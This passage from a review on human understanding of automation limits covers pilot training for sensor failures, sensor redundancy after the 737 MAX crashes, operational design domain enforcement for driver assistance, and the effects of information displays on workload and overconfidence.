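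In one exercise, the tube that measures air pressure for the airspeed reading was blocked. As the aircraft climbed, the reading rose although the true speed did not. The false reading disabled a mode that climbs at a set airspeed, but modes that hold an altitude or a rate of climb still worked. A pilot who knew which sensor each mode used could switch to one of the working modes instead of flying by hand.

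The pilots then faced six test flights, each with a failure.

| Training | Failures diagnosed correctly | Average time to find the best working mode | Median knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration with hints | 74% | 121 s | 7 of 10 |
| Exploration without hints | 51% | 125 s | 6 of 10 |
| Solution given first | 49% | 152 s | 7 of 10 |

The group with hints diagnosed significantly more failures than either of the others. It did about as well on new failures as on familiar ones, so its pilots had evidently learned more than the answers to specific failures. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the group without hints was significantly faster than the group that received the solutions first.

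The groups' scores on a multiple-choice test did not differ significantly, so that test alone would not have revealed the benefit. That fits the earlier evidence that pilots can know a fact about the automation and fail to apply it. But the test flights took place right after the training, and the pilots knew that failures were part of the exercise. It is unclear how much they would remember months later, on a flight where nobody had led them to expect a problem.

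When drivers explore a system's limits in training, an instructor can choose the failure, give a hint and reveal the cause afterwards. A driver who encounters a limit on the road may never find out why the car did not brake.

### Asking less of the operator

The remedies so far try to bring the operator's assumed observation function, h′, closer to the real one, h. Engineers can also change h. If the 737's autothrottle had always used the same altimeter as the active autopilot, the natural reading of the training material would have been correct, and the left altimeter's false height would not have cut flight 1951's thrust. This design removes a hidden dependency that pilots would otherwise have to remember. Its drawback is that a fault in the right altimeter would then affect both the autopilot and the autothrottle.

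Engineers can also match the machine's limits to ones that people already use. Seppelt and Lee describe a proposal to have adaptive cruise control reach its limits at the point where drivers would naturally stop following and start braking. That point varies between drivers, so the system would need some adjustment for each one.

#### Comparing sensors

Software can compare two sensors continuously, which a busy pilot cannot do. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree too much. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't tell which one is wrong, so it has to switch the function off or ask the operator. With three, it can use the reading that at least two sensors agree on.

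The benefit depends on how often the sensors fail together. Let p be the chance that a sensor gives a false reading during a flight, and c the chance that a single cause makes both false. The chance that both are false is then roughly

p² + c

If two sensors each fail independently on 1 in 1,000 flights, both will fail on about one flight in a million. If a shared cause disables both on only 1 in 100,000 flights, it will still produce ten times as many double failures as coincidence does. Adding another sensor of the same kind would do little to prevent failures caused by ice, fog or a common software error. The Royal Majesty's position alarm was also vulnerable to a shared cause.

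Self-driving software can also check its own perception. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) describes monitors that check for low confidence or images unlike the training data, so the car can switch to a safer state. Researchers have tested these monitors mainly on prototypes and standard data sets, and production cars show drivers only a coarse detection status. The monitors can also miss perception problems, as NHTSA's findings about Tesla suggest.

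#### Keeping the system within its limits

A manufacturer can write in the manual that a system is for motorways in clear weather, or it can prevent the system from working in any other conditions. The second option enforces the operational design domain, so drivers don't have to remember the conditions. A car could also use the stopping formula given earlier to slow down when its detection range shrinks.

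Rules about when a system may be used are easiest to enforce when the car can check a condition without relying on the sensor that might fail. A map and a satellite position are usually enough to identify a motorway. But to enforce a rule about fog, the car has to recognise fog, and a driver who trusts it to do so may stop checking. The system also needs a safe way to stop working mid-drive. If it simply switches off, the driver has to take over when the situation is already difficult, as the pilots of China Airlines flight 006 did when the autopilot was disconnected.

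Seppelt and Victor suggest that the industry could give up self-driving cars whose drivers must take over on request. That would leave shared driving, in which drivers know they are responsible throughout, and delegated driving, in which nobody expects them to step in. Delegated driving would largely remove drivers' need to predict the car's limits, but the manufacturer would have to make the car handle every failure within its operating domain. In shared driving, drivers would still need to know what the car can sense.

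### Does more information distract or mislead?

Seppelt and Lee's first experiment provides evidence against the claim that a constant display distracts people, which some designers give as a reason to show information only when something goes wrong. While driving, participants also answered spoken questions about restaurants. In the rain, those with the display answered in 2.86 seconds, compared with 4.06 for those without it (p = 0.033), and were no less accurate. The display apparently made following another car easier and left people with more attention to spare.

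That result does not hold for every display. Drivers who used Monsaingeon and colleagues' richer display rated their workload at 21.6 out of 60, compared with 16.2 for the others, and they looked at the instrument cluster more before bends and worn markings. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites one experiment in which drawing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load, and another in which colouring the objects the car had recognised improved awareness without increasing mental load. How much work a display creates seems to depend on what it shows and how it shows it.

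Adding more information can eventually stop helping. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, showed 35 people videos of rides in a fully automated car with three levels of spoken and other audio information. Trust and user experience improved when the car announced its route and manoeuvres as well as safety information, but adding details about sights and the destination made little further difference. These participants were passengers with nothing to supervise, and extra information may stop helping sooner for a driver who has to watch the road.

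Overconfidence is the more serious worry. With Monsaingeon and colleagues' richer display, trust rose by a median of one point on a ten-point scale, compared with zero in the other group, although driving improved only in fog. The researchers regard this increase as a benefit, which it would be if people came to trust the automation more where it worked and less where it did not. A single overall rating cannot show whether they did. The panels around Pepper are clearer evidence of harm, because people who misread them were very sure they were right.

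Designers can look for this problem by recording confidence separately for right and wrong answers, as Wang and colleagues did in the Pepper study, where an average for the whole group would have hidden it.

### What the studies measured

A remedy may help people predict what a system will detect without helping them respond in time. Few of the experiments measured both.

| Study | Prediction or knowledge | Trust, confidence or self-rated awareness | Response to a failure |
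|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, marks for Pepper's view | Whether Pepper could see an object | Confidence | – |
| Seppelt and Lee, first cruise control display | – | – | Braking, headway and collisions |
| Monsaingeon and colleagues, reliability display | Questions about limits | Trust | Steering and headway |
| Wang and colleagues, windshield graphics | – | Awareness and trust | Takeovers |
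| Hindemith and colleagues, explanations of a robot | Explaining recorded errors | – | – |
| Delft pilot training | Diagnosis and a knowledge test | – | Time to find a working mode |

Asking people to predict what a machine will do tests their mental model most directly, because they have to commit to an answer before it acts. The Pepper study did this, but only for one camera and stationary objects. Explaining an error afterwards is easier in one respect, because the person already knows that something went wrong. Ratings of trust and awareness are the weakest evidence, because people often feel they understand a system when they do not.

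Takeover performance matters most for safety, but it can improve for reasons unrelated to understanding. In Moeckli and colleagues' Iowa study for NHTSA, only one driver failed to respond to alerts when ACC exceeded its limits in critical events, even though most of the owners were wrong about how their own system treated stopped vehicles. An alert can compensate for such a misunderstanding only if the system detects that the driver needs to take over.
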